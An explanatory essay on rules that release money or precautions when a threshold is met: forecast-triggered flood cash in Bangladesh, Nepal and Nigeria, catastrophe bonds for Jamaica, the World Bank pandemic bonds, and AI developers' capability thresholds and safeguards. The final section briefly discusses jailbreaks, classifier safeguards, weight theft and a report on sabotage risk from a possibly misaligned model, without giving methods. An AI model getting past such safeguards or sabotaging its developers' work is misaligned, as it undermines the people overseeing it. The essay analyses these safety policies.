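According to WFP, CERF released $5.2 million on 4 July to three agencies to distribute cash, livestock feed, storage drums and hygiene kits. WFP sent 4,500 taka (about $53), enough for about two weeks' food, to each of 23,434 households by mobile phone. The money arrived an average of seven days before the local flood peak, whereas CERF-funded cash arrived 100 days after the peak in 2019. CERF also reported that the 2020 response cost half as much to run.

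The relief chief had already approved the spending, so nobody had to approve it in July. But that approval came only eight days before the readiness trigger. If it had taken two weeks longer, the agencies would have had a good forecast but no money to act on it.

WFP also paid fewer households than it had planned. It aimed to pay 40,000 and contacted 38,000 by phone, but about four in ten of the intended households got nothing, even though the trigger had worked. To save time, WFP had hired only one mobile-money company, bKash, so it could pay only people with a working bKash account.

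### What the early cash achieved

Pople and her co-authors used the households without a working account as a comparison group. WFP could not choose recipients at random during a fast-moving emergency, but both groups came from the same lists of vulnerable households and lived in the same areas. Ten to twelve weeks after the payments, the researchers surveyed 6,803 households that WFP had selected for payment and 2,235 that it had excluded.

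| Outcome | Excluded households | Difference for selected households |
|---|---|---|
| Children ate at least three meals the previous day | 80% | +4 points |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.03 | +0.38 |
| Did anything to prepare for the flood | 53% | +6 points |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | +4 points |
| Lost goats, sheep or pigs | 31% | −3 points |
| An adult went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | −18 points |

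Most of these effects are modest, and there was no significant effect on borrowing or, at that stage, on adults' diets. The effect in the last row is much the largest, but it comes from a smaller survey that relied on people's memories five months after the flood. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Dercon and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, found that selected households were 36 percent less likely to go a day without eating, and the 2026 version puts the figure at 62 percent. The cash probably did prevent some hunger, but the size of the effect is uncertain. By the five-month survey, the excluded households had caught up on children's meals and life satisfaction, but adults in the selected households were eating better.

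People with a working account may also differ from people without one. Those whom WFP selected were slightly better educated. Education is unlikely to explain the effects on welfare, since they were similar among people with no schooling. Other differences remain possible, and the researchers had no data on income or wealth from before the flood.

More fundamentally, the study compares cash with no cash, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from paying early. Pople and colleagues tried to find out by comparing villages where the flood peaked at different times after the first payment. Each extra day between payment and peak seemed to help slightly, but the result was no longer significant once they corrected for the number of outcomes tested. The payment may also have served partly as a warning, since only 60 percent of the excluded households had been warned.

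### The same cash, before or after the flood

Three randomised comparisons come closer to answering the question about timing. In each, all households were due the same sum, at randomly assigned times.

| Trial | Cash per household | Early payment | Later payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal, 2022 | $115 | From two days after the flood peak | About six weeks after the peak |
| Bangladesh, 2024 | $41 | From two days before the peak | One or two months after the peak |
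| Nigeria, 2022 | About $400 | 27 July | 7 November |

Christian and colleagues ran the first two trials, in 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh. A few weeks after the flood, when only the early group had been paid, that group scored 2.4 percent higher on a measure of diet and 6.8 percent lower on a measure of how often people skipped meals, borrowed food or coped in similar ways. People in the early group were also less anxious and depressed, and more satisfied with their lives. Once the later groups were paid, they caught up on nearly every measure but did not overtake the early group.

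In Bangladesh, about six weeks after the early payment, the early group was still eating better than the group that had to wait two months and had not received anything yet, so the benefits of early cash had not simply worn off. According to the WFP summary of the two trials, the advantage lasted up to six weeks in Nepal and between eight weeks and three months in Bangladesh, depending on the outcome. Early cash therefore gave people several better weeks during the worst of the crisis without leaving them worse off later, but the trials showed little sign of a lasting difference.

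The main advantage of waiting is that an agency can see which homes flooded and send the money there. These trials don't test that advantage, because WFP chose all the recipients before the flood, including those it paid afterwards. The results show that faster cash is better for the people who receive it, but not whether an agency should rely on a forecast to choose them.

In Nigeria, early cash had less effect on daily life. *Anticipatory cash transfer for climate resilience* (Balana, Adeyanju and colleagues, 2023) followed 1,450 households in six communities, all of which received flood warnings. Households paid early did more to prepare, but by December their spending on food and other goods did not differ significantly from that of households paid in November. The International Rescue Committee, the aid organisation that made the payments, has said that early cash reduced "negative coping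 strategies". Yet 59 percent of the early group and 64 percent of the later group were in the best category on the measure of skipping meals and similar strategies. This comparison doesn't adjust for other differences between the groups, but it doesn't support the claim as far as food is concerned.

Mogge, Röckert and Krähnert studied payments made to randomly selected Mongolian herders before the worst of an extreme winter, and also found no significant effect overall. About seven months later, only recipients who had started with smaller herds had benefited, with more animals and more meat from their own livestock. A subgroup result is weaker evidence than an overall one, but this one fits the findings from Bangladesh, where nearly all the recipients were very poor. If the pattern holds, who receives the aid may matter as much as when it arrives.

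### When the trigger comes too late

In Nepal, the early cash was late for anticipatory action. The forecast met the trigger on 8 October 2022, the river peaked the next day, and WFP began paying on 11 October. Nearly half of the early group had received its money about three days after the peak, and more than 90 percent within two weeks. According to a separate WFP brief, the trigger came three days before severe flooding. Even that would have been barely enough time, because WFP took three days to start paying.

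This was a miss by the definition used for the salted roads, because the response was not ready when the flood came. The households still benefited, since they also needed food after the flood peaked. Cash becomes gradually less useful the later it arrives, but help moving cattle to high ground is useless once the field is under water. An agency with a short or unreliable lead time should therefore prefer responses that still work if they arrive a few days late.

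The Nigerian trial shows another reason to leave some margin. When the IRC handed out the early cash in July, flash floods had already cut three of the six communities off from the main road, leaving them reachable only by wooden boat. The later payment came about two months after the planned date because the floods lasted so long and access was difficult, according to IRC's *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners*.

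### False alarms and stop mechanisms

A trigger set at a 50 percent chance will produce some false alarms by design. If the forecasts are accurate, half of the alarms that only just reach the threshold will be followed by a smaller flood or none. Even when a large flood comes, the alarm can be false for single villages, because a river gauge can't show which houses will stay dry. The 2020 Jamuna flood was one of the worst in decades, yet 13 percent of the excluded households in the Bangladesh survey said the water had stayed below floor level.

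The cost depends on what the agency hands out. Pople and her co-authors note that cash paid before a flood that never comes still goes to poor people, who mostly spend it on food. The cost-loss rule can take this into account. Suppose a dollar is worth 1.3 to a family just before a flood, 1 after it, and 0.8 if there is no flood. An agency that waits can keep the dollar when no flood comes and spend it after the next one, when it is worth 1. Paying on the forecast gains 0.3 if the flood comes and loses 0.2 if it doesn't, so with a flood probability of p it is worthwhile when

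p × 0.3 > (1 − p) × 0.2,

or when p is above 40 percent. If the agency bought something worthless without a flood, such as sandbags, the loss would be 1 instead of 0.2, and p would have to be above 77 percent. The values are invented, but they show why cash suits an uncertain forecast.

Agencies can also limit the cost with a stop mechanism, which halts the plan if a newer forecast no longer shows the flood. It can save only what the agency has not yet spent or handed out. Unused supplies can go back to the warehouse, but families will keep any cash already sent to their phones.

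In the 2020 pilot, the activation trigger similarly gave the agencies a chance to stop before paying anyone. If the five-day forecast had stayed below 20.35 metres, WFP would have spent a week on phone calls but made no payments. The agencies had little time to change course after 11 July, because the first payments went out three days later. A longer gap would have given them more chance to stop, but only by acting on a less certain forecast or paying people later.

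The number of activations worldwide is of little use for working out how many were false alarms. Agencies had 262 active plans in 2025 and activated plans 146 times. If every plan were for an event that happens once in five years, about 52 activations a year would be normal. The count may be higher because many plans are for more common events, because 2025 was an unusually bad year, or because some of the forecasts were wrong. To tell these explanations apart, agencies would have to record what happened after each activation, including whether the disaster hit the people they paid.

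### Growth during the aid cuts

Anticipatory action has spread quickly, but funding has not kept up. The figures below come from Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026), its announcement of the 2024 figures, and PreventionWeb's *Anticipatory action in 2024*.

| Year | Activations | Money released | Average per activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 47 | $53.8 million | $1.1 million |
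| 2023 | 98 | $198 million | $2.0 million |
| 2024 | 121 | $110.7 million | $0.9 million |
| 2025 | 146 | Almost $120 million | $0.8 million |

The 2025 activations took place in 54 countries. Figures such as the total of 9.6 million people include those reached only by a warning, according to Anticipation Hub's *Notes for Tables A1 A2 and A3*. Some organisations don't count these people as having received aid.

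Humanitarian budgets were shrinking at the same time. A projection published on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, showed funding falling by up to 45 percent between 2023 and the end of 2025. The money released for anticipatory action rose by about 8 percent from 2024 but was still about 39 percent below its 2023 level, a drop nearly as large as the largest fall projected for aid as a whole. The amount released each year also depends on how many floods and droughts the forecasts show, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the cuts.

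Money set aside in advance is a better measure of what donors are willing to commit. At WFP it rose from $72.6 million in 2024 (*10 Years of Action*) to $89 million in 2025 (*Anticipatory Action Year in Focus 2025*), while the number of people covered hardly changed, at a little over 6 million. The cuts had not reduced WFP's reserves by then, but the system relies heavily on a few donors. Germany and the European Union were the largest among those that provided data. Development Initiatives' *Falling short?* reports that Germany was the only donor with a numerical target for anticipatory action, 5 percent of its humanitarian aid, which it met in 2023. Such a target protects anticipatory action's share of the budget, but the amount still falls if the budget is cut.

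### Hazards that are easy to forecast

A rule that releases money on a forecast can help only with disasters that can be forecast. The IRC estimates that about 20 percent of natural disasters are highly predictable. Most of the active plans are for floods, droughts and tropical storms. AidEx's *Aligning finance with forecasts* (2025) describes Start Ready, a fund run by aid charities, as covering "modellable climate risks". Families who lose their homes in an earthquake may need help just as much, but these rules cannot release money for them because earthquakes cannot be forecast.

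The bias also affects which places and people get help. Bangladesh can forecast its rivers well because of its geography and decades of investment in measuring them. It has more plans than any other country. A poor country with few gauges is harder to cover. The Anticipation Hub notes that anticipatory action rarely targets the more than 123 million people who have been forced from their homes. Lists of residents, like the ones WFP used in 2020, are little help in finding people who have recently moved.

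Agencies have also used the method in unstable countries. Almost 40 percent of activations in 2024 were in fragile or conflict-affected countries, and they accounted for two-thirds of the funding, according to ReliefWeb. The Nigerian trial took place in an area with a long-running insurgency, but its trigger was based on rainfall and river levels, not on forecasts of the conflict.

How much the bias matters depends on where the money comes from. If donors add it to their existing aid, families on the Jamuna gain and earthquake victims lose nothing. If it comes out of a shrinking budget, reserving money for a forecast flood may leave less for an earthquake. For now the sums are too small to do much harm, since the IRC estimates that less than 1 percent of overseas aid is arranged in advance for predictable disasters. If that share grows, donors will need to protect a separate fund for unforeseen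 emergencies and let officials decide how to spend it.

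## Insurance and bonds that pay on a measured event

Unlike forecast-based aid, insurance that pays on a measurement can cover earthquakes, because instruments record the shaking as it happens. The Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility (CCRIF), a regional fund that insures governments, paid Jamaica $500,000 after an earthquake in 2016, according to *World Bank Should Course-Correct for More Flexible Cat Bond Trigger Conditions* (Ahmed and Rambarran, 2024).

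Parametric insurance pays according to a measured quantity, such as air pressure, rainfall or a number of deaths, so nobody has to assess the damage. Ordinary insurance pays for proven losses, so the policyholder has to submit a claim and an assessor has to check it. According to Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan (2025), in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, parametric insurance pays in days or weeks, while ordinary insurance takes months or even years.

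The drawback is basis risk, the chance that the measurement doesn't match the loss. Suppose a farmer's policy pays £5,000 if an accurate rain gauge in the nearest town records less than 200 millimetres over the growing season. One year storms soak the town but miss the farm, so the crop fails and he gets nothing. Another year the gauge records 190 millimetres while the farm gets 250, and he receives £5,000 despite a good harvest.

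### How a catastrophe bond works

A regional fund like CCRIF is too small to cover the worst hurricanes by itself. A catastrophe bond raises the money from investors before a storm hits. The World Bank issued one for Jamaica in May 2026.

1. Investors buy the bond for $200 million, which the World Bank holds.
2. Jamaica pays the World Bank a premium. Investors receive a market interest rate plus 6.75 percent a year for the risk.
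3. If no storm meets the trigger by May 2030, the investors get all their money back.
4. If one does, the World Bank pays Jamaica between 30 and 100 percent of the $200 million, and the investors lose that amount.

Jamaica never has to repay money it receives from its catastrophe bond. The World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026) puts the annual chance of some payment at 3.86 percent and of a full payment at 1.08 percent. If those odds stay the same, Jamaica has about a 15 percent chance of receiving any payment during a four-year period.

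The average payment works out at 2.48 percent of the bond a year, or about $5 million. At 6.75 percent, the cover costs about $13.5 million a year, so Jamaica pays roughly $2.70 for every dollar it can expect to get back. This would be a bad purchase if a dollar were always worth the same. If a dollar after a catastrophe is worth v ordinary dollars, the bond is worthwhile when

v × 2.48 > 6.75, or when v is above 2.7.

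A government that has just lost roads and tax revenue, and can borrow more only at high rates, may well value a dollar that much, but after a smaller storm it probably wouldn't. So Jamaica uses the bond only for the rarest and most severe hurricanes, and relies on reserves, credit lines and CCRIF for the rest.

### Hurricane Beryl and Hurricane Melissa

In July 2024 Hurricane Beryl passed just off Jamaica's southern coast, and the government declared the whole island a disaster area. Jamaica had a $150 million bond from the World Bank. Its terms divided the island and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes, each with a threshold for the air pressure at a storm's centre, which falls as a hurricane strengthens.

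The bond paid nothing. According to an investor's note quoted by Insurance Journal (2024), Beryl's path crossed six boxes, and the pressure was too high to trigger a payout in all of them. Artemis, a catastrophe bond news service, counted only two, with thresholds of 950 and 940 millibars. Robert Muir-Wood of the risk modelling firm Moody's says in Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond, delivering a big win* (2024) that Beryl missed by one or two millibars in one or two zones.

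The bond's smallest payment was 30 percent, so those one or two millibars cost Jamaica at least $45 million. With a scale that starts near zero, like the one in the EU's carbon market, such a small difference near the threshold would change the payment much less, but Jamaica would still have received almost nothing for Beryl.

Fifteen months later Hurricane Melissa hit the island directly, and its pressure and path met the conditions for a full payment.

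| | Beryl, July 2024 | Melissa, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank bond | Nothing | $150 million |
| When | – | Confirmed nine days after landfall, due by 1 December |
| CCRIF | About $26.6 million | $70.8 million for the cyclone, $21.1 million for rainfall |
| When | Amount known within three weeks | First payment confirmed within days, second soon after |

CCRIF paid both times because its thresholds are easier to reach. The figures for Melissa come from the World Bank's *Jamaica preparedness delivers after devastating hurricane* (2025), and the 1 December date comes from Business Insurance's *Jamaica to receive full $150 million cat bond payout*. The bond's money took about five weeks to arrive, which is slow for buying food and water but fast for rebuilding.

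Together the bond and CCRIF paid $242 million after Melissa. That is about a tenth of the damage from Hurricane Gilbert in 1988, which Ahmed and Rambarran estimate at $2.3 billion in 2020 dollars. A full payment from a parametric policy is the most the policy can pay, and it may not cover the loss.

The payment also used up the bond, so Jamaica had no such cover until the World Bank sold the replacement the following May. Most of the gap fell outside the hurricane season. Although investors in the old bond had lost all their money, 25 investors bought the new one, compared with 15 in 2024, and they accepted a slightly lower rate than the old bond's roughly 7 percent. Cover rose from $150 million to $200 million.

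### An error in the model for Malawi

Jamaica's bond bases its payment directly on the measured pressure. Other policies use a model to determine the payment from the measurement, which can reduce basis risk but can also create it.

African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency that offers governments drought insurance, uses a model to estimate from satellite rainfall data how many people will need help. In 2016 drought ruined much of Malawi's maize and left millions of people short of food, but the model's estimate was too low to trigger a payment.

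The agency then checked the model's assumptions against what farmers had planted. The model was based on a slow-growing maize, but many farmers had switched to a variety that ripens sooner and needs rain at a different time. With the right variety in the model, Malawi was due about $8 million. The agency announced the payment in November, seven months after Malawi had declared a national disaster.

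The rain was measured correctly, but the policy failed because the model didn't account for a change in farmers' behaviour. Testing the model against earlier harvests could not have revealed the problem. The insurer could reopen the result partly because it belongs to its members, which include the governments it covers. Jamaica couldn't have asked its bondholders to do the same after Beryl.

### The pandemic bonds

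In 2014 donors were slow to raise money for the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In response, the World Bank created the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility to pay poor countries quickly in the next outbreak. It had a flexible fund called the cash window and an insurance window worth $425 million. The insurance consisted of $320 million in bonds sold in 2017 and $105 million in similar contracts called swaps. Donors paid the premiums.

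The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the following conditions, all of which a coronavirus outbreak had to meet. "Eligible countries" here means those that can borrow from the World Bank, including China.

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Time | At least 12 weeks since the outbreak began |
| Cases | A running total of at least 250 |
| Deaths | At least 250 in eligible countries |
| Confirmation | More than 20% of reported cases confirmed |
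| Spread | At least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries |
| Growth | Cases in eligible countries rising exponentially |

Meenan counts seven conditions for the World Bank's pandemic bond to pay out in *The future of pandemic financing*. The World Bank had also clarified that the outbreak must affect at least one eligible country, according to Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank’s pandemic bond* (6 March 2020).

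#### Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo

The first large outbreak after the sale was an Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and killed more than 2,000 people. That was far more than the 250 confirmed deaths the bonds required, but they also required a minimum number of deaths in a second country. Four people died in Uganda after a family crossed the border for treatment, which was too few, so the insurance paid nothing. The cash window gave $11.4 million for a smaller Congolese outbreak in 2018 and $50 million to fight the larger epidemic in 2019.

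Madhav and colleagues argue that critics should have blamed the choice of events to cover, not the trigger, because the designers had always intended the insurance for epidemics in several countries. This is fair to the engineers who set the thresholds, but the World Bank also presented the facility as a way to stop outbreaks from becoming pandemics. Requiring deaths in a second country holds back the money until containment has failed. If Congo's health workers keep Ebola inside the border, the insurance doesn't pay for their work.

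#### COVID-19

The bonds paid out in 2020, after a series of delays. Zhu writes in an essay on the bonds that the spread condition was met on the day deaths in Iran passed 20.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | The outbreak begins, for the purposes of the bonds |
| 27 February 2020 | Deaths pass 20 in a second country |
| 24 March | Twelve weeks have passed |
| By 14 April | The first calculation finds that cases are not growing fast enough |
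| 16 April | A new calculation finds every condition met |
| 27 April | The facility divides $195.84 million among 64 countries |
| 30 September | The last of the money has reached them |

The amount follows from how the World Bank had divided the insurance. Class B, worth $150 million, covered coronaviruses in full. Class A, worth $275 million, was mainly for influenza, and only 16.67 percent of it could go to a coronavirus:

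150 + 0.1667 × 275 = 195.84.

Investors kept the other $229 million during the worst pandemic in a century because the virus was not a flu virus. The countries received an average of $3 million each.

The World Bank points out that the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases when the trigger was met, or 0.62 percent of the world's total. This suggests that the money came early, but poor countries also had few tests, so many cases may have gone unreported. Meenan notes that the reported cases came from 59 countries, a clear sign of an international crisis. The payout conditions had a similar problem, because confirming a case takes a laboratory and the countries that most need the money often have the fewest laboratories.

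### How stacked conditions delay a payment

When a trigger has several conditions and all must hold, it is met only when the last one is. If the conditions are met at times t₁ to tₙ and then stay met, the trigger date is

T = max(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ).

Adding a condition can therefore delay or prevent a payment, but never bring it forward. The deaths in Iran satisfied the spread condition on 27 February, when China had already had far more than 250 deaths. Without the 12-week wait and the growth test, the trigger would probably have been met that day, seven weeks earlier than it was. An outbreak that doubles every week grows 128-fold in seven weeks.

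Each condition also gives the trigger another way to fail. Suppose a severe pandemic has a 90 percent chance of meeting each of six conditions in time. If the chances were independent, it would meet all six only 0.9⁶, or 53 percent, of the time. Real conditions tend to be met together, so the true figure would be higher. But a designer who looks at each condition separately will still overestimate how often the whole trigger works.

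The growth test was the most fragile. It required new cases to accelerate over a 12-week period, and the calculation needed another two weeks of data. Some smoothing was sensible because health authorities report cases irregularly in the early weeks, and the radiation warnings were similarly right to require two high readings in a row. But waiting several weeks causes a much longer delay than waiting for one more reading. Meenan thinks the test could easily have failed if the reported numbers had followed a slightly different path, even though nobody doubted by April that there was a pandemic.

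The two trigger conditions added seven weeks of delay, but sending out the money took more than five months from 16 April. A faster trigger would have lost much of its benefit unless the facility had also decided beforehand how to divide and deliver the payment.

### Whose interests shaped the triggers

Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist who had coordinated its pandemic influenza work, published the best-known criticism of the pandemic bonds in *Nature* in 2019. GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet* quotes her argument that the bonds could appeal to investors only if their design made a payout less likely. Ahmed and Rambarran made a similar complaint about Jamaica's bond after Beryl, and Rambarran told Fortune that the market was "a one-way street".

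The World Bank replies that a looser trigger costs more. Jamaica's bond cost $13.5 million a year, 2.7 times the expected payment. If investors kept charging that multiple, a bond with twice the expected payment would cost about $27 million a year. With the same budget, Jamaica could buy only half as much cover. It would have had a better chance of a payment after Beryl, but less money after Melissa.

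This is a good answer for Jamaica. CCRIF and the government's reserves were meant to cover a storm like Beryl, and Conor Meenan of the Centre for Disaster Protection judged that the country had enough money without the bond. The claim that investors never lose is also wrong, because Jamaica received $150 million after Melissa, having paid about $21 million in premiums for 2024 and 2025. But one purchase that paid off doesn't show that the price was fair, and a mark-up of 2.7 leaves room to negotiate.

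Ahmed and Rambarran wanted softer triggers, such as a declared state of emergency, alongside the measured ones. Some World Bank credit lines already use both. Money from a credit line has to be repaid, so a government has less reason to declare an emergency just to get it. If a declaration released $200 million that Jamaica could keep, investors would charge for the risk that a minister might declare an emergency too readily.

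The affordability argument is weaker for the pandemic bonds. A stricter pressure requirement mostly removes payments for weaker storms, which do less harm. The growth test and the second-country condition made the pandemic insurance cheaper by ruling out payments in some of the emergencies that donors wanted it for, which could include epidemics that were killing thousands of people.

It is less clear that investors asked for these terms. Swiss Re and Munich Re, two large reinsurers, helped the World Bank design the insurance, and Swiss Re also sold the bonds. The World Bank (2017) reports that investors placed far more orders than it could fill, which fits Jonas's view that the terms suited them. But the World Bank used the demand to lower the interest rate, so donors benefited too. The World Health Organization helped choose the triggers, and Meenan doubts that investors wanted the growth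 test, because it made their risk harder to judge. The test did lower the premiums, which the donors paid.

Jonas is therefore probably right that the price of cover shaped the trigger, but donors on a fixed budget may be as much to blame as investors. The governments that needed the money paid no premiums, and only the donors had votes on the facility's steering body. Donors paid $107.2 million for insurance that returned $195.84 million. The World Bank still let it lapse in July 2020, whereas Jamaica, which pays its own premiums, bought more cover.

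Gavi, which funds vaccines for poor countries, has since adopted a less strict trigger for its First Response Fund, which started in 2024 with up to $500 million. The fund can pay within days of the World Health Organization declaring an international emergency, but a committee makes the final decision. Payment doesn't require a count of deaths in a second country or a growth test. Madhav and colleagues warn that governments may not be able to predict which outbreaks will qualify, and so cannot plan around the money as Jamaica can.

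## AI developers' capability thresholds and what happened when models reached them

The pandemic bonds paid only after a disease had killed hundreds of people, but AI developers have written rules meant to take effect before anyone is hurt, based on what a model can do in tests. Anthropic published the first set of these rules, known as a frontier AI safety framework, in September 2023 ("frontier" means the most capable models of the day). By early 2026 eleven other companies had followed, according to GovAI, and laws in California, New York and the European Union had begun to require them.

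### The parts of a framework

A typical framework works like this.

1. The developer names a feared harm, such as a terrorist releasing a biological weapon.
2. It sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would make that harm much more likely.
3. It tests its models for signs that they are getting close.
4. It commits to safeguards for any model that reaches the threshold.
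5. If the safeguards aren't ready, it delays the release or stops training until they are.

In Karnofsky's example from 2024, the threshold is the ability to coach a novice through making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The most direct test would be to give one group of novices a laboratory and the model, give another group the laboratory and a search engine, and compare how many succeed. Nobody can run this test, because any novice who succeeded would have made a real weapon. The Carnegie Endowment paper describes substitutes. Novices can attempt equally difficult steps with a harmless microbe. A human expert can stand in for the model in a chat to find out where novices get stuck, and testers can then give a real model the same problems. The cheapest and most common tests ask the model questions about biology and chemistry.

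Answering questions is easier than coaching someone through the work, so a model that fails the questions is very unlikely to be a good coach, though a model that passes may still coach poorly. Testers also have to work hard to find a model's best performance, since different instructions or extra tools may improve it. To allow for these uncertainties, a developer can leave a buffer by adding the safeguards when a model comes near the threshold, just as the town with nitrate in its well starts building before the water is unsafe.

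The safeguards have to prevent jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that get the model to break its rules, and theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief could then remove the model's training to refuse requests.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the threshold | Capability threshold | High or Critical capability | Critical Capability Level |
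| Biological and chemical weapons | Helping people with a basic technical background make one | Much the same at High, new kinds of threat at Critical | Similar to Karnofsky's example |
| Safeguards | A defined set, called ASL-3 | Enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Chosen case by case |
| If they aren't ready | Pause release or training | Delay release, or at Critical halt development | Pause, or add steps such as more precise tests |

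Google has revised its framework since 2024. The early version was closer to a contingency plan than a protocol, because it listed thresholds and safeguards without specifying which safeguards went with which threshold.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. In May 2025 it applied ASL-3 for the first time, to its model Claude Opus 4.

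Anthropic's tests had not shown that the model could help a novice build a weapon. Karnofsky has said the company acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Anthropic ran the assessment itself, and the final decision lay with its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. The policy required protection against jailbreaks and theft of the model's weights. To guard against jailbreaks, Anthropic added classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. To guard against theft, it limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights.

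Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with getting these classifiers built. Karnofsky agrees, and plausibly argues that blocking jailbreaks took work from many departments with other priorities, and that a published rule gave them a common goal. This is the company's own account, but the safeguards exist, and Anthropic put them in place without waiting for proof of danger.

Anthropic could also change the standard it had to meet. On 14 May 2025, it removed the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard. It reasoned that few employees could steal the weights, and that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to give large numbers of people dangerous help. The argument may be right, but Anthropic accepted it days before the stricter standard took effect.

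Anthropic had done something similar after its first year under the policy. A review found that one round of tests had finished three days late and that some tests had not used basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the buffer, which was meant to give warning before a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic (2026) reports that it responded by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. It also dropped the fixed buffer because it could not confidently predict how large the buffer should be. Without that prediction, nobody can do the lead-time calculation that the town used to decide when to start its treatment plant.

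### The zone of ambiguity

After the activation, Anthropic tried to find out whether the risk was high. Among other work, it supported a large laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Anthropic uses the term "zone of ambiguity" for the range in which tests cannot show whether a risk is low or high.

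The zone exists partly because easy tests are better at ruling danger out than at confirming it. Suppose that one in ten models at some stage of development could coach a novice. A model that can do so passes the question test 99 percent of the time, and a model that can't passes 60 percent of the time. The chance that a model is dangerous is then

after a fail: (0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.40) = 0.3%

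after a pass: (0.1 × 0.99) / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.60) = 15%.

A model that fails the test is almost certainly not dangerous, but a pass raises the chance that it is dangerous only from 10 to 15 percent. Under the cost-loss rule, 15 percent may be enough to justify a classifier, which costs little compared with the losses from a catastrophe. A long pause costs the company far more, so it needs stronger evidence or a larger avoided loss to justify it. A developer will also have trouble persuading Congress that everyone should stop because of a model that is probably harmless.

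### OpenAI's precautionary High ratings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so it needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, so it also needs safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends a rating, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

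In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not have definitive evidence that either model had reached the threshold, but it could not rule this out, so it rated both High as a precaution and released them with the High safeguards.

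According to OpenAI, in June 2025 it set out how it would strengthen safeguards, expand testing and work with outside experts as its models approached the High threshold for biology. This was a readiness step like the hospitals' planning in the outbreak example, and it meant that reaching the threshold did not require a long delay.

A rule that requires safeguards whenever danger can't be ruled out suits tests that are better at ruling danger out than at confirming it. Nobody can count the rule's false alarms, though. A council that grits a road because frost is forecast can check the next morning whether the road froze. But if a model with good classifiers never helps anyone build a weapon, the classifiers may have prevented it, or the model may never have been able to help.

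### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

The ASL-3 safeguards were feasible, but those for the next level were not, at least for one company. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0, which dropped the general pledge to pause if safeguards weren't ready. The existing ASL-3 protections stayed in place.

Anthropic gives three reasons. Because of the zone of ambiguity, it could not make a convincing public case for action by other companies or governments. Governments had moved slowly, and federal policy in the United States had turned towards competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to build the stronger safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

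These reasons rest on the argument that if a careful developer stops and its rivals don't, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that stopped loses its ability to do safety research and influence the others. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. It also considered defining the next level to make compliance easy, but rejected the idea as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

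The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans, which don't depend on what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. The strongest security measures are now only recommendations. In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, grades its own progress on them, and issues a Risk Report every three to six months.

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) still commits the company to delay development or release as needed in two situations.

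- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Here "highly capable" means able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. The model and the competitors must both meet the conditions, so these promises share the weakness of the pandemic bonds, which could not pay out until the last of several tests was met. Evidence about competitors will be especially hard to get, since companies keep their unreleased models secret. The first promise is also unusual because the delay can end when Anthropic no longer believes it has a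 significant lead, even if the model is no safer.

### Karnofsky's argument about distorted tests

Karnofsky's other argument doesn't depend on competition. Under the old policy, if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to stop or slow down at great cost. He said this created enormous pressure inside the company to conclude that its models lacked the relevant abilities or that its safeguards were on track. He didn't think anyone had made an unreasonable call, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He also thought that goals far out of reach did little to motivate people, unlike the ASL-3 goal of blocking jailbreaks, which had been ambitious but achievable.

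There is some evidence for the pressure he describes. One of Anthropic's earlier thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but that ruling it out was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than the company would have liked. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had made the risks from a misaligned model acceptable. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage even though it said the model had not crossed the threshold. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one.

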